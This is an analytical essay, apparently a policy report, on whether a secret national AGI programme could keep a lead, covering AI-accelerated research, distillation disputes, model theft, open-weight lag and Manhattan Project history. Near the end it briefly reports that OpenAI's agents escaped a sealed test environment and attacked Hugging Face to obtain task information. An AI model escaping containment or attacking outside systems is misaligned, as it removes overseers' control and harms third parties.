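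The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work led by Claude rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but that doesn't show that research sped up, because the share also rises when Claude takes over a task that a person would have finished just as quickly. Anthropic built the index behind these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work that AI has done.

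In September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, which would do more of the work itself under human supervision, by March 2028.

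Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

Arithmetic explains some of the difference. If AI did 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. The parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole, which is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when human reviewers could not keep up with the code Claude produced.

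### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter test than METR. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- **The return to research effort.** They put it at 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year.
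- **The help AI gives to research.** Since coding agents appeared, each extra point on Epoch AI's index has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent, on a rough calculation from engineers' own reports.
- **The effect of better methods on AI.** A tripling in efficiency adds about 7 points to the index, which gives a value of 6.5 in their units.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. A 10 per cent improvement in methods would therefore make AI good enough to produce a further improvement of about 6 per cent, then one of less than 4 per cent, and so on until the effect faded. For the process to sustain itself, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent instead of 9. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", but add that it appears to be getting stronger.

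This estimate dates from mid-September, seven weeks before METR's report, and several of its inputs are guesses. It includes no data on how much developers spend on running AI for research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year and methods are not, the return to research is below 1 and the feedback is weaker than estimated.

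METR's doubling is consistent with this result because Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing, and feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research while inputs grow. The gap between two developers can also widen in those conditions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly describes how research can speed up without becoming self-amplifying, and can become self-amplifying before anyone notices it speeding up. A closed programme could therefore misjudge its own position, and its rivals would have even less information about it.

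### Experiments and harder ideas

An AI system doing research can suggest a thousand changes to a training method in a day, but the developer still needs chips to test them. OpenAI says each of its researchers now runs more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but it also has far more compute than it did then, so AI agents may not be the cause of the increase. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

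The strength of this limit depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If an AI system can predict which of its ideas will fail, a developer needs chips to test only the few that remain. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far research labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. If labour cannot replace compute, a state with a brilliant private model but few chips would gain little from using that model to develop better ones.

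Research also gets harder as developers use up the easier ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. The model can include this by dividing the pace by a term for rising difficulty, with strength c:

dA/dt = (1 + bA) / (1 + cA)

With b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the 4-month gap grows to 5.4 months instead of 11 after two years. If c is larger than b, the gap shrinks, because the leader reaches the harder problems and slows down before the rival does.

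AI may also help with only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, which AI can make twice as fast but no faster. Progress of this kind would come in spurts, and a leader in the middle of one could mistake it for a permanent acceleration. AI might instead improve quickly at AI research and other tasks that are easy to check, but more slowly at the work a government wants it to do. The programme would then have a larger lead on its own tests than in practical use.

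METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more data. Thezvi extrapolates from the report to fully self-improving AI in less than a year, but calls the extrapolation naive. The extrapolation also assumes that none of these obstacles would hold back progress during that time.

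Secrecy could weaken the feedback. According to *Recursive Criticality*, developers that share their improvements can become self-amplifying as a group even when none of them could do so alone. A closed programme could still read what the others published, but it would have to rely on its own discoveries if its methods had become too different from theirs or if they shared results only among themselves. If its feedback were then half as strong as the group's (b = 0.25 against 0.5), a programme that started 4 months ahead would lose its lead after about 19 months.

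## How knowledge reaches rivals despite secrecy

A developer that keeps its best model private stops rivals from using it, but they can still learn to build one like it. They can read what the developer publishes, hire its staff, make the same discoveries independently, study its products, train on its models' outputs or steal its files. A government can block some of these almost completely but only slow others, and every measure has drawbacks.

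### Publication, staff and independent discovery

Publication is the easiest channel to close. A government running a programme can forbid its researchers to release papers, code or weights, but it cannot recall the transformer or the many strong open-weight models already public. A ban would also hide less now than it would have in 2017, because the leading American companies already keep most of their training methods secret. Without publication, the programme would lose the help of outsiders who find errors in published work and improve on it.

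Staff who change jobs carry knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. The law can punish people for taking documents, but they will still remember what they learned. A programme could impose long notice periods, so that what people know is out of date by the time they join a rival, or divide the work so that few people know all of it. But long notice periods would put off recruits, and dividing the work would make it harder for teams to help one another. No public figures show how much of any follower's progress came from hiring.

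Secrecy cannot prevent independent discovery, because researchers in different countries start from the same papers and work on the same problems. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, without publishing its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model. By contrast, an open model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek did have a hint, because o1-preview had shown every developer that the approach worked and was worth devoting chips to. A programme that announced nothing would withhold such hints, but it would also give up any prestige or deterrence from an announcement.

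In simulated races, too, several teams often reach radically transformative AI at the same time. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports this finding, based on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. Such results depend partly on the game's rules, so they are weak evidence about real laboratories.

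### Released products and distillation

Anyone who buys access to a model can see what it does well, how fast it answers and what it costs. Rivals then know which abilities are possible and which ones customers will pay for. The developer can hide the model's intermediate reasoning or limit each customer's use, but it has to show customers the answers. Both restrictions also inconvenience honest customers.

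Rivals can also train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use it to turn their large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor that distils another developer's model without permission gets worked examples from a better model, for a fraction of the cost of developing the ability independently.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it claims that the companies bought access through resellers. When Anthropic released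 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China, alleging that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically.

In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, this became a dispute between governments. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, then said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. The Indian Express' *China accuses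 US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with advanced Nvidia chips and using such systems in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

Moonshot attributed the model's performance to original changes in its architecture. China's commerce ministry also rejected the charge, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry cited the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

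The short interval is ambiguous evidence, because a company that trains on a rival's outputs can also release a model soon after the rival does. But Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs only late in development. Anthropic's count of exchanges is evidence of an effort to learn from Claude, but it does not measure how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in a high estimate of what distillation contributes, because it supports export controls on chips and uses the campaigns to argue that rapid Chinese progress does not prove the controls ineffective.

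A programme with no outside users would end distillation of its models, but it would lose the revenue and user feedback from selling access. Less drastic measures would stop only some distillation. Anthropic checks accounts more strictly, looks for suspicious patterns of use and shares its findings with other developers, but it reports that a single network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A ban on all distillation would hurt American developers as well. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the US administration accused Moonshot of copying while defending open-weight models and "legitimate" distillation. In Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the outlet's technology editor argues that a country cannot stop software at the border and should strengthen its own defences.

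### Theft, and whether one project is easier to protect

A rival that stole only the leader's weights could use the model for research, but it would fall behind again when the leader trained a successor. Stolen methods would help the rival train later models if it had the chips. Soviet spies took knowledge of methods from the Manhattan Project.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in their games, and cite RAND's 2024 report on securing AI model weights. Players risk no real sanctions or arrests, so the games show that informed people consider theft an obvious move, but not how often it would succeed.

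Weights are easier to guard than methods. They fill very large files, so a developer can keep them in a few places and watch for unusual amounts of data leaving. Every data centre that serves customers needs a copy, so a programme with few users could keep fewer copies than a company that sells access worldwide. But a training method may fit on a page or in a researcher's memory. Protecting either also slows the work, because researchers have to ask permission to copy, move or test things they now handle freely.

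Whether a state should combine its AGI work in one project is disputed. In Forethought's note on merging Western AGI projects, Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could also spend more on protection than any single company and use the government's best defences. But it would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it with more resources and start sooner, before the defences were ready. An early theft would yield a weaker model, which would limit the damage if the project had time to improve its security afterwards.

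A larger project is also easier to steal from, because every employee and building is another way in for a thief. Merging three laboratories of 1,000 staff each adds nobody to watch if the project makes no new hires, but expanding it to 10,000 staff to beat China would more than triple the number.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five laboratories has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. If any theft would be a disaster, because a criminal group could misuse even the fifth-best model, a single merged project is safer as long as its own risk is below 41 per cent. If the concern is that a rival state will catch up with the leader, only theft of the best model matters, and the merged project is safer only if its risk is below 10 per cent.

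This difference helps explain why Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would protect weights better against less capable thieves than against China. China has the skill to overcome stronger defences and would want the weights more if it feared losing the race. A spy inside a merged project could also learn the methods of all five former laboratories, unless the project kept its teams apart and so lost some of the benefit of merging them.

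Instead of merging companies into one project, the government could require strict security at each of them, or provide it. Companies would have good commercial reasons to meet a high standard if they had to meet it to stay in the market. Forethought does not reach a firm view on whether a single project would have its model weights stolen less often. For a lead over China, the security case for merging is weak, because separate companies could get most of the same protection, while a single project would find it harder to avoid extra attention from Chinese intelligence.

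### How far behind followers have been

Several studies have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by checking when a closed model had the same score. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 with its index of general ability, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

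*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the cyber skills of two Chinese models with those of earlier closed models. It used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, including one in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October.

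| Source | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber, short tasks | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

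The trend is unclear. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's average for general ability was only 3 months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The lower estimates of the lag depend partly on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scores. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag rises from 4 months to 6. The average capability gap was 8 points, which would take about 7 months to close at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year.

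Public tests may also overstate the ability of open models, whose developers seem to tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks. On a widely used public test of software engineering, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 81. On CAISI's own private test, in which models translate programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap may be smaller on the public test partly because that test is too easy to separate good models. But GLM-5.2 was also significantly weaker on the private test than Opus 4.6, although its developer, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

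Unreleased models are a bigger problem for measuring a secret lead, because Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public test results. Anthropic's private models show that a hidden lead of three months is realistic. If progress is steady, a hidden lead of that size would turn a measured lag of four months into a true lag of seven, unless the follower had hidden as much progress.

Other errors have the opposite effect. AISI did not optimise its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Epoch AI's analysis only covers the period up to 28 May, before Fable 5 and Kimi K3 came out.

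Followers also kept the lags this short while they could buy access to the leaders' products or copy them. A closed programme would remove that access, so its rivals could well fall more than 4 to 7 months behind. How much further behind they fell would depend on how much they had been learning from the leader.

### A model of catching up

A simple equation combines the follower's own research with what it learns from the leader. Let G be the gap between them in years of progress:

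dG/dt = (1 − f) + (b − c)G

The leader makes one year of progress a year before any feedback, and the follower makes f by itself. The catch-up rate c covers all the channels, so the follower gains cG a year from them. Feedback from AI-run research has strength b for both. All the values here are illustrative.

If c is larger than b, the gap settles where the right-hand side is zero:

G = (1 − f) / (c − b)

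If f = 2/3, c = 1 and b = 0, the gap settles at 4 months. The follower then makes 8 months of progress a year by itself and gains another 4 by learning from the leader, so it keeps pace but never catches up. If secrecy halves the catch-up rate, c, to 0.5, the gap settles at 8 months.

Every case in the table starts with a gap of 4 months and f = 2/3. The lag is calculated on the assumption that the follower starts at zero progress, as in the earlier model of feedback.

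| b (illustrative) | c (illustrative) | Gap after two years | Gap in the long run | Calendar lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 months | Stays at 4 months | 4 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 months | Settles at 8 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 months | Settles at 8 months | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | Grows without limit | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25 months | Grows without limit | 11 months |

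Without feedback, secrecy widens the gap slowly. Halving the catch-up rate eventually adds 4 months to the gap, but only 2.5 months in the first two years. A government that expects AGI within that time would get little more than half of the benefit.

With feedback, the gap settles only if c is larger than b. At b = 0.5 and c = 1, it settles at 8 months. If c drops to 0.5, learning removes as much of the gap as feedback adds, and the gap grows by 4 months every year. If c falls below b, the gap grows faster each year. Under these conditions, a moderate improvement in secrecy could turn a stable lead into a growing one. If b were about 1, which is one rough reading of METR's figures for Anthropic, the gap would keep growing unless c was above 1.

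As in the earlier model, a growing gap does not necessarily give the leader more time. With b = 0.5 and c = 1, the gap widens from 4 months of progress to 6.5 in two years, while the lag shrinks to 2 months. With any feedback and any leakage, the lag in this model eventually shrinks. Perfect secrecy prevents that, but it would require the government to stop the follower from making the same discoveries independently, or to rely on the follower making different ones.

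If a follower stole everything the leader knew, the gap G would fall to zero in a day, and with b = 0 and c = 1 it would grow back to only 2.5 months after a year. Stealing the weights alone would do less damage, since they do not include the methods. The equation also assumes steady leakage, whereas hiring, publication and theft come in bursts.

We cannot tell from the measured lags how much a closed programme would gain, because different values of f and c produce the same gap. With b = 0, a follower with f = 2/3 and c = 1 stays 4 months behind, and so does one with f = 11/12 and c = 1/4. If the leader cut both off completely, the gap would grow by 4 months a year in the first case but only 1 month a year in the second. The dispute over distillation is largely about which case describes China. American officials attribute much of Moonshot's progress to copying, which implies a high c. Moonshot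 and the commerce ministry credit Chinese research, which implies a high f.

Cyber skills offer a partial test, because American developers block advanced offensive requests in the models they sell, which leaves outsiders few such outputs to train on. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. On a test of writing programs that exploit software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading American models 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained on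 Claude's outputs about general knowledge and programming, and so missed the skills that are blocked in Claude's public version.

This pattern fits a follower that depends heavily on the leader's products, but it could also fit one that relies entirely on its own research. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and either kind of follower could have been far behind them three months later. GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. CAISI found that its general ability matched a model released six months earlier, while its cyber ability matched one released only four months earlier. If Z.ai had learned mainly from what American companies let the public see, its cyber ability should have lagged further than its general ability. At least one Chinese developer can apparently make progress where it has little to copy, and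 cutting off access would slow such a developer less than American officials hope.

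## What the nuclear races showed about secret leads

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a state developing a technology in secret and finishing years ahead of its rivals. The United States pooled its scientists, hid the work, chose which foreigners to admit and later shut out its closest partner. American officials also had to guess how fast their rivals were moving, and they sometimes greatly overestimated and sometimes greatly underestimated that speed.

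### What pooling achieved

The American effort began slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany might be working on a bomb, and Roosevelt set up a committee. By the spring of 1940 it had allocated only $6,000, to buy graphite for experiments, according to Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I*. Some of the pressure to move faster came from Britain, where two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that 5 kilograms of uranium could explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. Winston Churchill sent British studies to Roosevelt, who approved a large programme in October 1941.

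The project moved quickly once it had money and priority. The army took charge in 1942, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. At its peak, the project's annual cost was 0.4 per cent of the American economy, and El Cronista's *Albert Einstein, científico* puts the number of participants at more than 130,000. Much of the effort went into factories for enriched uranium and plutonium, an industry that pooling created almost from nothing.

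This speed did not keep the United States ahead for long, because the Soviet Union pooled its resources too. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* points out that the Soviet physicists took no longer than the Americans, who had started in early 1941. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, about four and a half years after the American start, and his scientists tested a bomb about four years after the American test. The lag was therefore close to the gap between the starting dates.

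### How long the monopoly lasted

The American nuclear monopoly lasted a little over four years, until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had expected it to last about eight years. By comparison, the best open-weight AI models have recently trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, so the nuclear lead was seven to twelve times as long.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb. In October 1946 analysts predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

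| Event or forecast | Date | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 4.1 |
| British forecast of the first Soviet test | January 1951 | 5.5 |
| First Soviet test, if espionage saved two years | August 1951 | 6.1 |
| First British test | October 1952 | 7.2 |
| American forecast of the first Soviet test | Mid-1953 | 8.0 |

The analysts' main mistake was to assume that a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviet Union. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet mines often had to work with ore that was only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. The Americans and British bought up foreign sources, and from April 1946 Western governments restricted exports of equipment that could help produce uranium. The analysts assumed that these measures were working and forecast a later date for the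 first Soviet bomb.

They had evidence against this assumption. In 1947, a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, more in a week than the United States made in a year. Calcium of that purity had no use outside a nuclear programme. With that much calcium, the Soviet Union could have been producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts rejected this conclusion because it required more ore than the country had, according to pre-war geological surveys. But the Soviet Union was already mining deposits in the Urals that those surveys had missed.

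American controls on advanced chips could lead to the same mistake. An official who assumes that the controls work may discount evidence that China has more computing power than the controls should allow, and so overestimate the American lead.

### How much time the spies saved

At least four people passed secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. *Oscar Seborer*, a history paper from the laboratory, names Theodore Hall, Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Seborer. Historians identified Seborer only in 2019. He worked at Los Alamos as an engineer and passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

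Estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet bomb programme range from months to about two years. Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports the view of David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the programme. An article by the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for all the spies combined, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* gives two years for Fuchs alone and calls that conservative. These figures are untestable judgements about what Soviet physicists would have worked out for themselves.

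Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research". According to the New York Review of Books, he followed the American route, working on both plutonium and enriched uranium. But he still had to obtain uranium ore, which came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and new mines in Central Asia that used prison labour. Stolen designs could bring the test forward only when the design was causing the delay, and for much of the time the uranium shortage probably mattered more.

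If the spies did save two years, they account for about half of the error in the American forecast, which was wrong by nearly four years. Steury mentions other help that the forecasters did not allow for, including captured German scientists and technical information that the United States published after the war. The Soviet scientists also knew that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

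The United States did not know how much information it had lost to spies. British police arrested Fuchs only in February 1950, a little over four months after the American government announced the Soviet test, and Seborer's role stayed hidden for about 70 years. A closed AGI programme could similarly plan for a lead of several years without knowing that a rival had stolen some of the research behind it.

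### What silence revealed

Secrecy also alerted the Soviet Union to the American project. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet nuclear physicist serving as a Red Army officer, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and had classified their results, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Flyorov wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet research.

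His letter was only one influence on Stalin. The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* says that Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 after pressure from scientists and intelligence reports about the Anglo-American project. It remained small, and in September 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading with Lavrenti Beria, head of the secret police, for more support. Stalin gave Kurchatov everything he asked for only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

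The Soviet Union therefore responded only in a limited way when it discovered the secret project, and fully only after seeing it succeed. This is some evidence that secrecy helped protect the American lead, since an open project might have persuaded Stalin to start his crash programme earlier. It also suggests that a closed AGI programme would lose much of this protection once its government used the results in a way that rivals could see.

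Stalin and his colleagues also wanted to keep their 1949 test secret, so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own work, according to *JOE-1* (2009), a history of how the Americans detected the test. They did not know that the United States had a system for detecting nuclear tests. President Truman announced the discovery in September 1949 and four months later ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

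Flyorov's method of inferring a secret programme from missing papers would work less well on AI. Leading American companies already keep most of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, so a missing paper is weak evidence of what a government is doing. Foreign observers would learn more if hundreds of well-known researchers left public life at once, or if several companies stopped releasing new models.

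### Shutting Britain out

Britain had supplied early calculations, and a team of its scientists worked on the American bomb. In 1946 Congress nevertheless passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which forbade the government to share nuclear weapons secrets with any other country, including Britain.

British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested one off the coast of Australia in October 1952. Some ministers might have wanted an independent weapon even if the United States had kept sharing its technology, but the McMahon Act made the case easier by cutting Britain off. The act may also have slowed the British programme, which produced its first test three years after the Soviet one. However, Britain was also short of money after the war and gave its project less priority than Stalin gave his.

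The ban came too late to protect the original secrets, and an earlier one would have stopped only Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team. The other three known spies at Los Alamos, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, were Americans. Fuchs was probably the most valuable of the four, so keeping the British out might have delayed the Soviet bomb considerably, but it would also have deprived the Manhattan Project of the rest of the British team.

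Congress relaxed the law in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the two countries resumed close cooperation on nuclear weapons. By then, excluding Britain had helped to create a British nuclear programme and had not prevented the Soviet one. An ally shut out of an American AGI programme might respond as Britain did, if it could get the chips.

### Rivals that were not racing

The United States started the Manhattan Project mainly because it feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 the German leadership decided against an all-out effort. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) explains that armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. The time estimate was sensible, since the United States needed about three years from the same point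 with far greater resources.

When the Americans captured Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, in 1945, his team had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done in December 1942. Steury's claim that Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when he was captured is therefore hard to accept.

According to the Bulletin article, the American sprint did not deter Hitler from building or using a bomb, and it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. But nobody in Washington knew this in 1941, and holding back would have been disastrous if Germany had succeeded. It is harder to defend continuing the project after November 1944, when American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist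 at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody followed him.

Americans made a similar mistake about missiles. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. An official American report then warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, a "missile gap". Intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961. The United States hurried to build its own.

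In 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence drastically cut its estimate of the Soviet missile force. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, later put the true figure at four missiles, against about 40 American ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the overestimate by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Secrecy made his bluff believable, but it also provoked an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind.

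American officials thus expected the Soviet bomb four years later than it came and overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. More secrecy makes both kinds of error more likely, and a government cannot tell from the secrecy which kind it is making. Researchers use models of racing behaviour to study how this uncertainty affects each side's incentives.

### What the United States did with its monopoly

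The United States made its clearest use of the monopoly in the first month, when it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and Japan surrendered. The Soviet Union had also declared war on Japan that week, so historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender.

After that the monopoly achieved less. In 1946 the United States proposed placing atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, although only the United States had the bomb. The Americans supplied the city by air until he lifted the blockade the following May. The bomb may have discouraged him from going further, but it did not prevent a direct challenge.

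One reason was that the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. Another was that the armed forces doubted how much bombing would achieve. The *Harmon Report* (1949), an American military study, expected an atomic attack to make the Soviet command "limit, postpone, or abandon certain campaigns", which falls well short of surrender. It also predicted that the Soviet Union would retaliate as severely as it could, and warned that the destruction would make postwar problems worse.

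The United States was also unwilling to exploit its nuclear monopoly. The Federation of American Scientists article notes that the West did not try to expand its territory during that period or launch a preventive war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. A more ruthless government might have tried either, and a state that is behind cannot safely rely on the leader's restraint.

Some people at the time thought that losing the monopoly had changed everything. Irving Kaufman, the judge who sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death for atomic spying, blamed their crime for "the Communist aggression in Korea" (quoted in Berlinski, *A Reactor in Every Kitchen*). The Berlin blockade is evidence against this claim, because Stalin took that serious risk before he had a bomb. But he might still have been more cautious over Korea if the monopoly had lasted.

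A four-year monopoly therefore did not let the United States impose its will on its main rival. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if superintelligence is a more useful weapon than a dozen atomic bombs, for example because it could disable an opponent's forces without destroying cities. That is possible, but the atomic case does not support it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear races are a useful guide to a closed AGI programme only if AI resembles the bomb in the ways that mattered. The most obvious difference is ownership. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) points out that private companies hold the main know-how in AI and make most of the investment, so governments have already missed the chance to monopolise its development. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) relays a colleague's remark that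 winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that cut today's AI companies off from customers would risk such a crash. But profit is not the only thing that keeps a project going, since the Manhattan Project had no shareholders and still outlived its original purpose.

Gibbons, writing in September 2026, objects to the nuclear comparison partly because of who is in charge. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, but voters chose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of AI companies answer mainly to investors, though their decisions could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons also contrasts the military standard of "surety", which requires nuclear weapons to stay safe, secure and under control, with the way AI companies earn money by spreading their models widely.

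She wants regulation that applies to every developer. But a supporter of a closed programme could use both objections, since such a programme would put an elected government in charge and stop wide distribution. Her third example is harder for that supporter to answer. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. A closed AGI programme would have to keep outsiders away, as a bomb programme does, and also contain the system it was building.

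AI also has far more uses than the bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even an old, crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, so what matters most is whether a country has one. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A country whose best model is six months old can still use it in its factories, hospitals and army, and loses much less than a country without a bomb did in 1946. The article accepts that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make the nuclear comparison fit better, but calls that idea unproven.

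The atomic case probably also makes a secret lead look safer from theft than it would be in AI. Fuchs could hand over drawings, but the Soviet Union still needed years to make plutonium, whereas stolen model weights need only chips to run on. A *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised in Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* makes the same contrast, noting that governments can track nuclear materials much more easily than the components of AI.

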